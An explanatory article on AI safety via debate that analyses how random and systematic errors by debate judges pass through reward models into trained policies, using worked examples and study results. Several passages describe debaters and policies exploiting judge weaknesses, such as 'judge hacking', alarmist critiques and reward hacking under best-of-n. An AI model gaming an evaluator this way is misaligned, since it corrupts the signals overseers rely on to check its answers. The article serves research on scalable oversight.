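# How errors by debate judges pass through reward models into trained policies

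## How a debate verdict becomes a training signal

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because training on human ratings works only when people can understand the behaviour they are rating.

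Both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose whatever is false in the other's case. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who may not have thought about passports, now has to settle a small point of fact instead of comparing two destinations.

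Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat the claim as an empirical matter, true in some settings and perhaps false in others. They can show how far a weak judge might get if debaters played perfectly. For example, a debater might claim to know exactly how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but the debater must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, so the opponent points to that half. Repeated halving shrinks the dispute to a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

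The paper's only experiment was much less ambitious. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. That is a large gain, but the liar still won on about one image in nine.

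### What the verdict is for

Sometimes a debate verdict only helps a person make a decision, so a wrong verdict affects only that decision. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while two human debaters who had read them argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

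Verdicts can also train the debaters to argue better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites 2024 work by Arnesen and colleagues in which training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate.

Finally, a verdict can grade the answers of a model, called the policy, that people will later use without debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows how to train an image classifier with debate. A wrong verdict has a longer-lasting effect when used as a grade than as advice, because it changes the policy's weights and so can affect its answers to other questions.

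In practice, training debaters is much like training a policy. The 2018 proposal trains the debaters themselves, but once training is over, users can take a debater's opening answer and skip the argument. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, takes the same approach. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which means training on an AI judge's scores. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the first answer at deployment. The critic, and anything the policy writes after its first answer, are used to make the training signal accurate.

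### From an answer to a reward

In the DeepMind set-up, the policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, receives a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution. The same model, prompted as a critic, then reads the solution and writes a critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes on whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times independently, and the share of favourable votes becomes the policy's reward. If six of the eight votes are favourable, the policy receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a longer version, the policy also answers the critique before the judge votes. The judge stays fixed throughout and has no access to the answer key, which Kenton and colleagues use only to measure how often the judge was wrong.

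This setup uses the verdict directly as the reward, so every answer the policy writes during training needs its own debate. That is feasible with an AI judge but not a human one. Irving and colleagues anticipated the shortage of human time and suggested training a model to predict the human's decision. The model would judge most debates, and researchers could compare its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

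A reward model lets developers score an answer without holding a new debate. They collect questions, answers and verdicts, fit a model that predicts the verdict from the question and the answer, and then use its prediction as the reward. If the model predicts an 80% chance of acceptance, the answer might earn 0.8. Lambert's textbook on training with human ratings, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), describes reward models as proxy objectives. Training raises the predicted chance of acceptance, but developers care about the true reward, the one an error-free judge would give, and they can measure that only on tasks with known answers.

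Using a reward model reduces the number of debates needed, but it also removes the critic, who in a live debate can point to the bad step in a particular solution. The reward model receives only the solution and must predict from old verdicts what a critic would probably have found.

### What training does with a reward

The simplest way to use a reward is best-of-n, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes n answers to a question (64, for example), the reward model scores them, and developers keep the one with the highest score, whether it scored well for good reasons or bad. The method takes so little compute that Gould and colleagues used it in 2026 as a stand-in for debate training, as Kenton and colleagues note.

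Reinforcement learning changes a language model's weights. The model assigns a probability to every answer it could write. A policy-gradient step takes an answer the model has just written, computes which small change in the weights would make that answer more probable, and multiplies the change by a number that represents how good the answer was. Lambert explains that a positive number makes the answer more likely in future and a negative number makes it less likely. The calculation includes no separate test of whether the answer is correct, so correctness can influence the policy only through the reward.

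The multiplier is usually a comparison with an average, which researchers call the advantage. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the average comes from the policy's other answers to the same question. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set the loop out in four steps: sample a group of answers, score each one, standardise the scores within the group, and update the weights. The standardised score of an answer with reward r is

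advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If the judge accepts two of four answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each accepted answer gets an advantage, or multiplier, of +1 and each rejected answer gets −1. An accepted answer that is wrong gets the same advantage as one that is right. If the judge accepts only one of five answers, the mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the accepted answer gets +2 and the others get −0.5 each. A mistaken acceptance therefore has a large effect on hard questions, where acceptances are rare. If the judge gives every answer the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

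After many such steps, a policy can end up far from where it started, writing text that scores well but is useless. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but ends in a badly wrong answer. Training usually limits this drift with a KL penalty, which subtracts some multiple of the KL divergence from the reward being maximised. KL divergence measures how far the current policy has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over answers the current policy writes, of the log-probability the current policy gives each answer minus the log-probability the starting policy gives it. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and an answer that has become 100 times more probable contributes about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100.

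*DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations include the penalty, though many developers who train reasoning models on automatically checkable answers switch it off. A fallible judge is a reason to keep it, but it penalizes a move towards right answers as much as an equally large move towards wrong answers that the judge accepts.

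### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge who accepts or rejects answers can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that the judge rejects. Suppose a judge rules on 200 answers, half of them right:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right answers | 90 | 10 (false negatives) |
| 100 wrong answers | 30 (false positives) | 70 |

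Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. But it depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Given 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the same judge would accept 162 of the right ones and reject 14 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise to 88%, although its judgement would be no better. A judge that accepted everything would reach 90% on that mix and be worthless for training.

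Youden's index, J, avoids this. It is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, so in the table J = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, whatever the mix of right and wrong answers. Rad and colleagues write it as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge that accepts everything, or tosses a coin, has J = 0. If J is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. In training, if the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, J is the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers, which in the table is 0.90 against 0.30.

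J gives the two error rates equal weight, which is debatable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate as a way to label answers but did not train a policy on the labels. They argue that false positives matter more because they teach a policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false negatives only withhold reward from good answers. Under GRPO, this somewhat understates the harm of false negatives. If the judge rejects a correct answer but accepts others in its group, the correct answer gets a negative advantage and becomes less probable. Still, a false positive can teach the policy a new wrong behavior, which seems worse.

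### Where errors enter

Some errors begin with a flaw that nobody mentions. Michael and colleagues reviewed the wrong verdicts in their human debates and found that in 46% of them, the debater on the correct side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. A judge who relies on the debaters to find flaws has little protection against such omissions.

Other errors come from misleading arguments. With a single expert and no opponent, 52% of the judges' mistakes in the same study arose because the expert had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent helps, but can also mislead the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton found their trained critics writing in bold and capitals and insisting that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Solutions that mislead the judge produce false positives, and critiques that mislead it can produce false negatives.

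Judges also make mistakes when the arguments in front of them are adequate. In a third of the wrong verdicts in the human debates, the judge had stopped too early, after a single round or just after a change of mind, before anyone could reply to the judge's latest reasoning. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, which is rating an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. In two of the five model pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, the AI judge tended to summarise the critic instead of checking the critic's claims. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when there was no critic, but in 16–31% when there was one.

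If a reward model is trained on the judge's verdicts and then used to score the policy's answers, it adds its own errors. Some of the verdicts it learns from are wrong. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels are incorrect even in PRM800K, a mathematical reasoning dataset that trained annotators labeled carefully. The reward model also has to score answers unlike those it learned from, because the policy keeps changing. The *DeepSeekMath* team therefore tried retraining the reward model on new answers from the current policy, mixed with 10% of older data.

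Neither accuracy nor J shows what caused a mistake or what kind of answer it involved. The 30 false positives in the table might be scattered randomly among the 100 wrong answers, or they might be exactly the 30 that end with a confident but empty check of the result. The judge's J is 0.60 in both cases. A policy trained on thousands of these verdicts can learn to write a confident check far more easily than it can learn to exploit random errors. Which of the judge's errors still affect the policy after averaging over many verdicts?

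## Random and systematic errors in debate verdicts

Whether a judge's error survives averaging depends on whether anything about the question or the answer predicts it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw this line for verifiers, meaning programs or models that mark answers right or wrong. An error is random if, given that an answer is right (or wrong), nothing else about the question or the answer changes the chance of a mistake:

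P(error | question, answer, right or wrong) = P(error | right or wrong).

A judge with only random errors may still make one kind of error more often than the other. For example, it might reject 10% of right answers and accept 30% of wrong ones. Every wrong answer would still have the same 30% chance of acceptance, whatever its length, topic or tone.

A systematic error breaks this equality because it recurs whenever the question or the answer has some property. For example, a verifier might accept a wrong number if it is close to the right one, or accept any answer that contains a certain keyword. Random error rates stay the same throughout training, as Egashira and colleagues point out, but systematic error rates change as the policy writes more or fewer answers with the property.

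Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors and added a narrower term, "exploitable error", for a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. A systematic false negative is never exploitable because it only withholds reward, although a policy may learn to avoid whatever triggers it. A false positive isn't exploitable either if the policy never produces the trigger, so a weakness in a judge that is harmless with one policy can be dangerous with a more capable one.

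### Two judges with the same score

Suppose a policy writes 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong. In each group, 40% of the answers have an authoritative style, meaning that they name theorems, never hedge, and end by saying that the result passed a check. The style therefore doesn't help predict whether an answer is right.

Judge R works out the correct verdict every time and then flips 20% of its verdicts at random. Judge S accepts every right answer and every answer in the authoritative style.

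| Answers | Judge R accepts | Judge S accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 right, authoritative | 32 | 40 |
| 60 right, plain | 48 | 60 |
| 40 wrong, authoritative | 8 | 40 |
| 60 wrong, plain | 12 | 0 |

Judge R accepts 80 of the 100 right answers and 20 of the 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is (80 + 80)/200 = 80%, and J = 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6. Judge S accepts all 100 right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is (100 + 60)/200 = 80%, and J = 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.6. When half the answers are right, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so two judges with the same accuracy also have the same J.

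The judges differ when the answers are split by style. Judge R has J = 0.6 on both plain and authoritative answers. Judge S is perfect on plain answers (J = 1) and useless on authoritative ones (J = 0), so its overall score is the weighted average, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A developer who compared all 200 verdicts with an answer key would see no difference between the judges unless they also recorded each answer's style.

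Only judge S's score depends on the mix of styles. If 80% of answers were authoritative instead of 40%, judge S would accept 80% of the wrong answers and its J would drop to 0.2, while judge R's would stay at 0.6. Training a policy on rewards from judge S would favor a higher share of authoritative answers.

### Repeated votes, shared mistakes and hard questions

An AI judge usually generates its words partly at random, so it can reach different verdicts on the same transcript. Taking a majority vote over repeated readings reduces this sampling noise. If judge R has an independent 20% chance of flipping the correct verdict at each reading, the majority of nine votes is wrong only about 2% of the time. Voting doesn't help judge S, because all nine of its votes go to the authoritative answer.

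Random error includes more than sampling noise. When a person clicks the wrong button, the dataset stores the mistake, and rereading the label does not remove it. The error is still random because nothing about the answer predicted it.

Voting can also make a verdict worse. If a judge accepts a particular wrong answer on 60% of readings, a majority vote over nine readings accepts it 73% of the time. More votes make the result more likely to match the judge's usual verdict, even when that verdict is wrong.

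*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives a formula for separating chance from bias. The test puts a flaw into the reasoning of a response, which should change the judge's verdict. Let RR be the share of cases in which the verdict nevertheless stays the same, CR the share in which the judge repeats its verdict on an unaltered response, and b the share of flaws it really overlooks. Then

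RR + CR − 1 = b(2CR − 1).

Suppose a judge's verdict stays the same in 25% of the flawed cases, and the judge repeats its verdict 90% of the time. The left side, which is the excess over chance, is then 0.15, so b = 0.15/0.8, or about 19%. Chance accounts for the other six points of the 25%. For the judges in the study, the left side ranged from 1% to 12%.

One judge can have a systematic error that other judges don't share. If only Judge S is swayed by authoritative prose, a second judge would catch many of the resulting mistakes. In practice, though, AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge model called Jev was confidently wrong, and the median verdict of three other language models matched Jev's answer in 82 of them. Some of those cases may be errors in the benchmark's labels, since a wrong label would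 also lead nearly all the models to disagree with it.

Some errors depend only on the question, which the policy does not choose. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. These false negatives are systematic, but the policy cannot avoid them by switching to easier problems. If a judge rejects every answer on some topic, the policy learns nothing about that topic.

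Errors about particular questions can also be harmful. A judge may accept wrong answers on a topic only when they agree with its existing beliefs. Although the policy can't choose the topic, it can learn to give the answer the judge expects whenever the topic comes up. Gupta and Joshi define systematic error by properties of the response alone, while Egashira and colleagues also include the question. The second definition fits debate better because a judge's beliefs are usually about particular questions.

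### AI judges and plausible answers

Researchers can test whether a judge's errors are systematic by grouping wrong answers by some property and comparing how often the judge accepts the answers in each group. AI judges working without a debate do make systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi report that some will approve a response containing only a colon. In one study they cover, single symbols and stock openings, such as an announcement of step-by-step reasoning, produced average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for GPT-o1. The properties that trigger these errors are easy to identify, and any policy could learn to produce them.

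Other triggers, such as plausibility, are much vaguer than a colon. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a judge that sees a proposed answer scores how plausible it is, not whether it is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the judge passed 72% of a policy's answers before the policy was trained against it, although only about 20% were right. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, it must have accepted roughly 65% of the wrong ones. Language models are well suited to producing plausible answers.

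### What a critic corrects

A debate should reduce such errors, because the judge no longer has to find the flaw alone. Elasky and colleagues measured how much it helps. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. In the comparison condition, which the researchers call open consultancy, the proposer argued for its own solution and no critic replied. The researchers used 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, for which they could check every solution automatically.

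They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for identifying right solutions with a score for identifying wrong ones. A commenter on their blog post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even if it is guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, replied with J and with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong solutions rejected. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so every gain in balanced accuracy is a gain twice as large in J. The gains of debate over consultancy were:

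| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1 (points) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | −0.01 |

The values in the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gain in the first row depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. It fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the judge did better without a critic with that prompt. Still, the answer to the objection about macro-F1 is convincing, since guessing cannot raise J.

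On the three pairings that improved, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and false negatives stayed roughly flat. These figures appear to be shares of all verdicts, not of wrong solutions. In the larger Qwen pairing, 73.7% of the solutions were right, accuracy rose by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy by 14.3. It follows that the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by about 28 points, while the share of right solutions it accepted hardly changed. The judge's labels would therefore reward wrong solutions much less often than the 7.3-point fall suggests.

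Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a gain. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct debate verdicts they reviewed. Qwen3-4B checked in 61–67% of cases without a critic and in 25–53% with one. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, which also had the weaker judges on the coding tasks, so the five pairings can't show which condition matters more or whether both are just signs of a more capable model.

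In the first version of the blog post, Elasky and colleagues describe one success and one failure. In the success, a programming task asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs, made a table of checks and accepted the code. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, the judge traced n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the code. In the failure, the critic correctly objected that another program broke when n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that wrongly showed the code handling n = 0 as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection.

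The tree example shows a systematic error that debate removed. A judge that tests code only on the samples provided will accept any program that passes them, even if it fails on other inputs. Debate can also introduce errors, because the judge may adopt the critic's mistakes. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. In the June 2026 update of the post, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identifies) for the larger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564.

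Part of that drop must come from difficulty, since problems that are too hard for the critic will often be too hard for a weaker judge. But inheritance probably played a part too. The critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions rather than inventing objections, so a type of flaw that the critic tends to miss becomes a type of false positive in the verdicts. The critic and judge in each pairing also came from the same model family, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

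The update added competition mathematics, and debate then helped in five of eight combinations of model and subject. The commenter's other objection still stands, because the critic in these experiments chose its own side and had no stake in winning, which makes the format more like an elaborate grader than a contest. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial and plan to test the zero-sum version. Their current results cover only the errors a judge makes when the critic is trying to be accurate.

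### Judges who already believe the wrong answer

Systematic error can come from a judge's existing opinion as well as from missing a flaw. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate could overcome such opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it only supported exploratory research. Anyone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will lean towards the false statement.

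In each experiment, about half the judges held the correct general belief and about half the incorrect one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Judges who read a debate on the statement in question improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. When a single AI consultant argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Even after reading a debate, judges got about 42% of the questions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

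Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. When the researchers assigned them no belief, most could already answer the questions correctly. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not statistically significant. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o showed no significant change. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is below chance.

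The researchers then used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, to give each AI judge a correct or incorrect general belief. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 50.8% of cases overall, but its accuracy was 93.4% with the correct belief and 8.1% with the incorrect one. A judge that tossed coins would score about 50% in both groups. The belief decided nearly every verdict, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this, just as the overall J doesn't show the difference between judges R and S. Before the debates, the two groups had scored 91.4% and 13.1%, so debate strengthened the effect.

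Repeated voting would hardly change those verdicts, because the researchers ran the proprietary judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. The prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned perspective and to revise its view only if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of its resistance to changing its verdict may reflect instruction-following rather than belief. Other models were less rigid with the same kind of prompt. Among judges with the incorrect belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2.

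People also have a more general prior that the AI probably knows best. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. The participants read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. They became more confident in the answer, even when it was wrong. That experiment did not include debate, but a preliminary one included short AI arguments for both options. Participants who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. Deferring to an answer because the AI gave it is a systematic error.

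Carro and colleagues also tried juries. When people voted, the accuracy of the group verdict rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. With each vote weighted in proportion to the juror's confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since individual verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall but 74.0% of the time when the judge was at least 75% confident. Discussion after the debates did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

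Juries of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did not gain significantly from voting, whether they had three members or seven. A shared systematic error would produce this result, because a majority with the same wrong belief outvotes the rest. Requiring three-member juries to reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mainly because accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in juries where most members held the correct belief. Seven-member juries drawn from several models improved through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but their members also had different personas, so it's unclear how much the mixture of models contributed.

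### Why debaters find the judge's weaknesses

Neither Elasky's team nor Carro's trained its debaters against the judge, so their error rates apply to the arguments models make without such training. Training debaters to win changes which arguments the judge hears, because each update makes winning arguments more probable, whether they won because they were sound or because the judge has a weakness. A debater can therefore learn to exploit a weakness without knowing what it is and without anyone intending deception.

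A debater can find a judge's rare weakness with a fairly small search. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong claim 10% of the time with ordinary arguments, but always accepts it when the argument uses a certain kind of false analogy. If 2% of a debater's arguments contain the analogy, the judge errs about 12% of the time on average. If the debater instead drafts 50 arguments and submits one that contains the analogy whenever any of them does, it will have such a draft with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, and the judge's error rate rises to about 67%.

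A debater gains nothing from the same search when the judge's errors are random. If the judge has the same 12% chance of wrongly favoring each draft, no draft is a better choice than any other. A debater might keep the draft that won in a trial run, but a new verdict on that draft would still be wrong 12% of the time.

Debates that break a question into parts give a dishonest debater even more control. In the debate over a count of primes, repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single number. If the judge classifies every number correctly except 91, which it mistakes for a prime, a liar can overstate the total by one and always put the surplus in the half that contains 91. After enough halvings, the dispute comes down to whether 91 is prime, and the judge sides with the liar. The judge's average accuracy on primes is almost perfect, but the liar chose the one case where it fails. The opponent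 can point out that 7 × 13 = 91, so the trick works only with errors that the judge would still make after a good reply.

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's cognitive blind spots. Carro and colleagues cite *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which applies this argument to debates that split questions into parts. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors. The paper argues that what matters is the judge's reliability on whatever claims a debater can reach, which average accuracy may not reveal. Carro and colleagues note that, by this standard, their own experiments test the average case, because they assigned the statements their debaters argued for.

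Some direct evidence that selection can exploit a judge's errors comes from Arcadia Alignment, a research group that applied best-of-n to solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, using a weaker judge's scores. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. On grid puzzles, the same procedure improved accuracy by about 20 points, so the judge's scores were a good guide there. When a critic replied to each programming solution before the judge scored it, stronger selection no longer reduced correctness. Ten problems is a very small sample, but the direction agrees with what Kenton and colleagues found when they trained a policy against an AI judge with and without an opponent.

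An opponent helps because a bad argument has to survive a reply as well as impress the judge. But an opponent rewarded for winning will also learn whatever makes the judge reject an answer. Debate therefore removes weaknesses in the judging that a rebuttal can expose, while both sides keep looking for weaknesses that a rebuttal can't expose.

### Do biases that both sides can use cancel out?

Defenders of debate argue that because the two debaters have equal skill and face the same judge, any trick available to one is available to the other. If both use it, its effects should cancel and the verdict should depend on the evidence.

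This is plausible for some biases. Elasky and colleagues mention that AI judges are known to prefer longer answers and to be influenced by the order in which answers appear. Suppose a judge in effect gives each side points for evidence and length. The honest debater has six points for evidence and the liar has four. If only the liar writes at length and earns three extra points, the liar wins seven to six. If both do, the honest debater wins nine to seven. A word limit produces the same balance more easily, and researchers can deal with order bias by running each debate twice with the arguments swapped, as Carro and colleagues did.

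A judge's bias cancels out only if both debaters can exploit it equally, and often they can't. A judge that trusts precise figures and citations favours whoever can supply them, which gives an advantage to a debater willing to invent them. An honest opponent can say that a citation is fake, but a judge that can't look it up has only one debater's word against the other's. The debate format can also give the two sides different biases to exploit. When a proposer defends an answer and a critic attacks it, the proposer gains from sounding confident and the critic from raising alarm, and there is no reason to expect a judge to be equally susceptible to both.

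The argument fails completely for prior beliefs, because the bonus goes to an answer rather than a way of arguing. Suppose the judge already believes the false answer, and this adds three points to the liar's score. The liar now wins by ten to nine even when both sides write at the same length, and the honest debater can't gain those points by changing style. Only evidence strong enough to outweigh the belief can help. Carro and colleagues' debates come close to a direct test, since both debaters were copies of the same model with the same word limit and number of turns. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with the incorrect belief did worse after hearing both sides, falling from 13.1% to 8.1%, but rose from 11% to 21% with a single consultant.

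Results for the human judges in the same study, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, show that evidence sometimes outweighs belief. How often this happens will depend on the judge, the question and the quality of the honest side's case. Average accuracy is a poor guide to it, because the same bias favours the honest side when the judge's belief is true. A judge who is usually well informed can therefore score highly on a representative test and still be almost impossible to correct on questions where its belief is false.

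## Why random errors average out, and what they cost

Random errors do less damage than a judge's fixed beliefs or blind spots because they give no kind of wrong answer an advantage over any other. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. The true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, a wrong answer earns a and a right answer earns 1 − b, and one formula covers both cases:

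expected verdict = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward.

The factor in brackets, J, is 0.6 for a judge who accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a policy improves from 40% right to 50% right, a gain of 0.10, its average reward from this judge rises by only 0.06, from 0.54 to 0.60.

The constant a drops out of training because methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, which includes a. This leaves the true difference between answers, multiplied by J. As long as J is positive, right answers get higher rewards than wrong ones on average.

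*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) lets the two error rates differ from question to question. Answers to the same question stay in the correct order if J is positive for that question, but answers to different questions may not. For example, a wrong answer to a question on which the judge accepts 60% of wrong answers gets a higher average reward than a right answer to a question on which it accepts 50% of right ones. GRPO and best-of-n avoid this problem because they compare only answers to the same question.

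### What a reward model learns from noisy verdicts

Developers usually fit a reward model by minimising cross-entropy. If the model predicts a chance s of acceptance, its loss is −log s when the judge accepted the answer and −log(1 − s) when the judge rejected it. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of answers of a certain kind. The average loss on them is

−q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

which is smallest when s = q. Given enough verdicts, the model's score for an answer is therefore the share of similar answers that the judge accepted.

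An answer often doesn't contain enough information for the model to determine whether it is right. If answers that look like a given answer are right with probability c, the judge accepts a share a + Jc of them, and that share becomes the score. For the judge with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, answers with a 20% chance of being right score 0.42 and answers with an 80% chance score 0.78. Scores lie between 0.3 and 0.9 instead of between 0 and 1, but they stay in the same order, so best-of-n would pick the same answer as it would with a model fitted to perfect verdicts.

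Fixed cut-offs are less safe than rankings. If a judge accepts 60% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, the reward model will give even an obviously wrong answer a score of 0.6. A developer who counts everything above 0.5 as right would then accept every answer, while a cut-off of 0.75 would accept only the right ones.

This assumes the model has enough verdicts to average over. A large network trained on too few can memorise individual verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

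### The price in labels

Suppose a developer wants to know whether solutions that include a worked check are right more often than solutions without one. If the true difference is d, the judge's acceptance rates differ by only Jd. The chance variation in an acceptance rate falls with the square root of the number of verdicts, so the developer needs 1/J² times as many verdicts to see a difference of Jd as clearly as a difference of d.

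When the two error rates are equal, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, which gives these prices:

| Judge's accuracy | J | Labels needed, as a multiple of perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 |

Replacing 10,000 perfect verdicts would take about 28,000 from a judge who is right 80% of the time, and a million from one who is right 55% of the time. These multiples hold when about half of the answers being judged are correct. If 90% are correct, the 80% judge would need to give about 5.9 times as many verdicts instead of 2.8, because perfect verdicts then vary much less but noisy ones still vary a lot.

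Learning theorists found the same factor long before language models. In *Learning from Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird studied a learner that chooses among N candidate rules when chance flips each yes-or-no label with some probability f below one half. They proved that the learner can simply pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If f is 20%, the true rule disagrees with about 20% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong in a tenth of cases disagrees with about 26%. With enough labels, that gap becomes unmistakable. To find a rule with an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

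2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2f)²)

labels. With equal error rates, 1 − 2f is J, so the number again grows as 1/J².

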